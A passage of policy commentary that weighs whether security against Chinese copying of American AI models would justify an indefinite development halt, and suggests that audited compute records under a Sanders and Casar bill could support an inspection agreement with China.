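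The two replies partly conflict. If better security stops Chinese companies from copying American models, slowing American research will do less to slow China. If security fails, China slows down with the United States but stays close behind. The United States would probably keep a lead for a while in either case, but neither reply justifies an indefinite halt.

A longer halt would need an agreement with China, and the Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements. Domestic law could help prepare for one. If American companies already had to submit audited accounts of their computing power, negotiators could offer to open those records to foreign inspectors and ask China to do the same.
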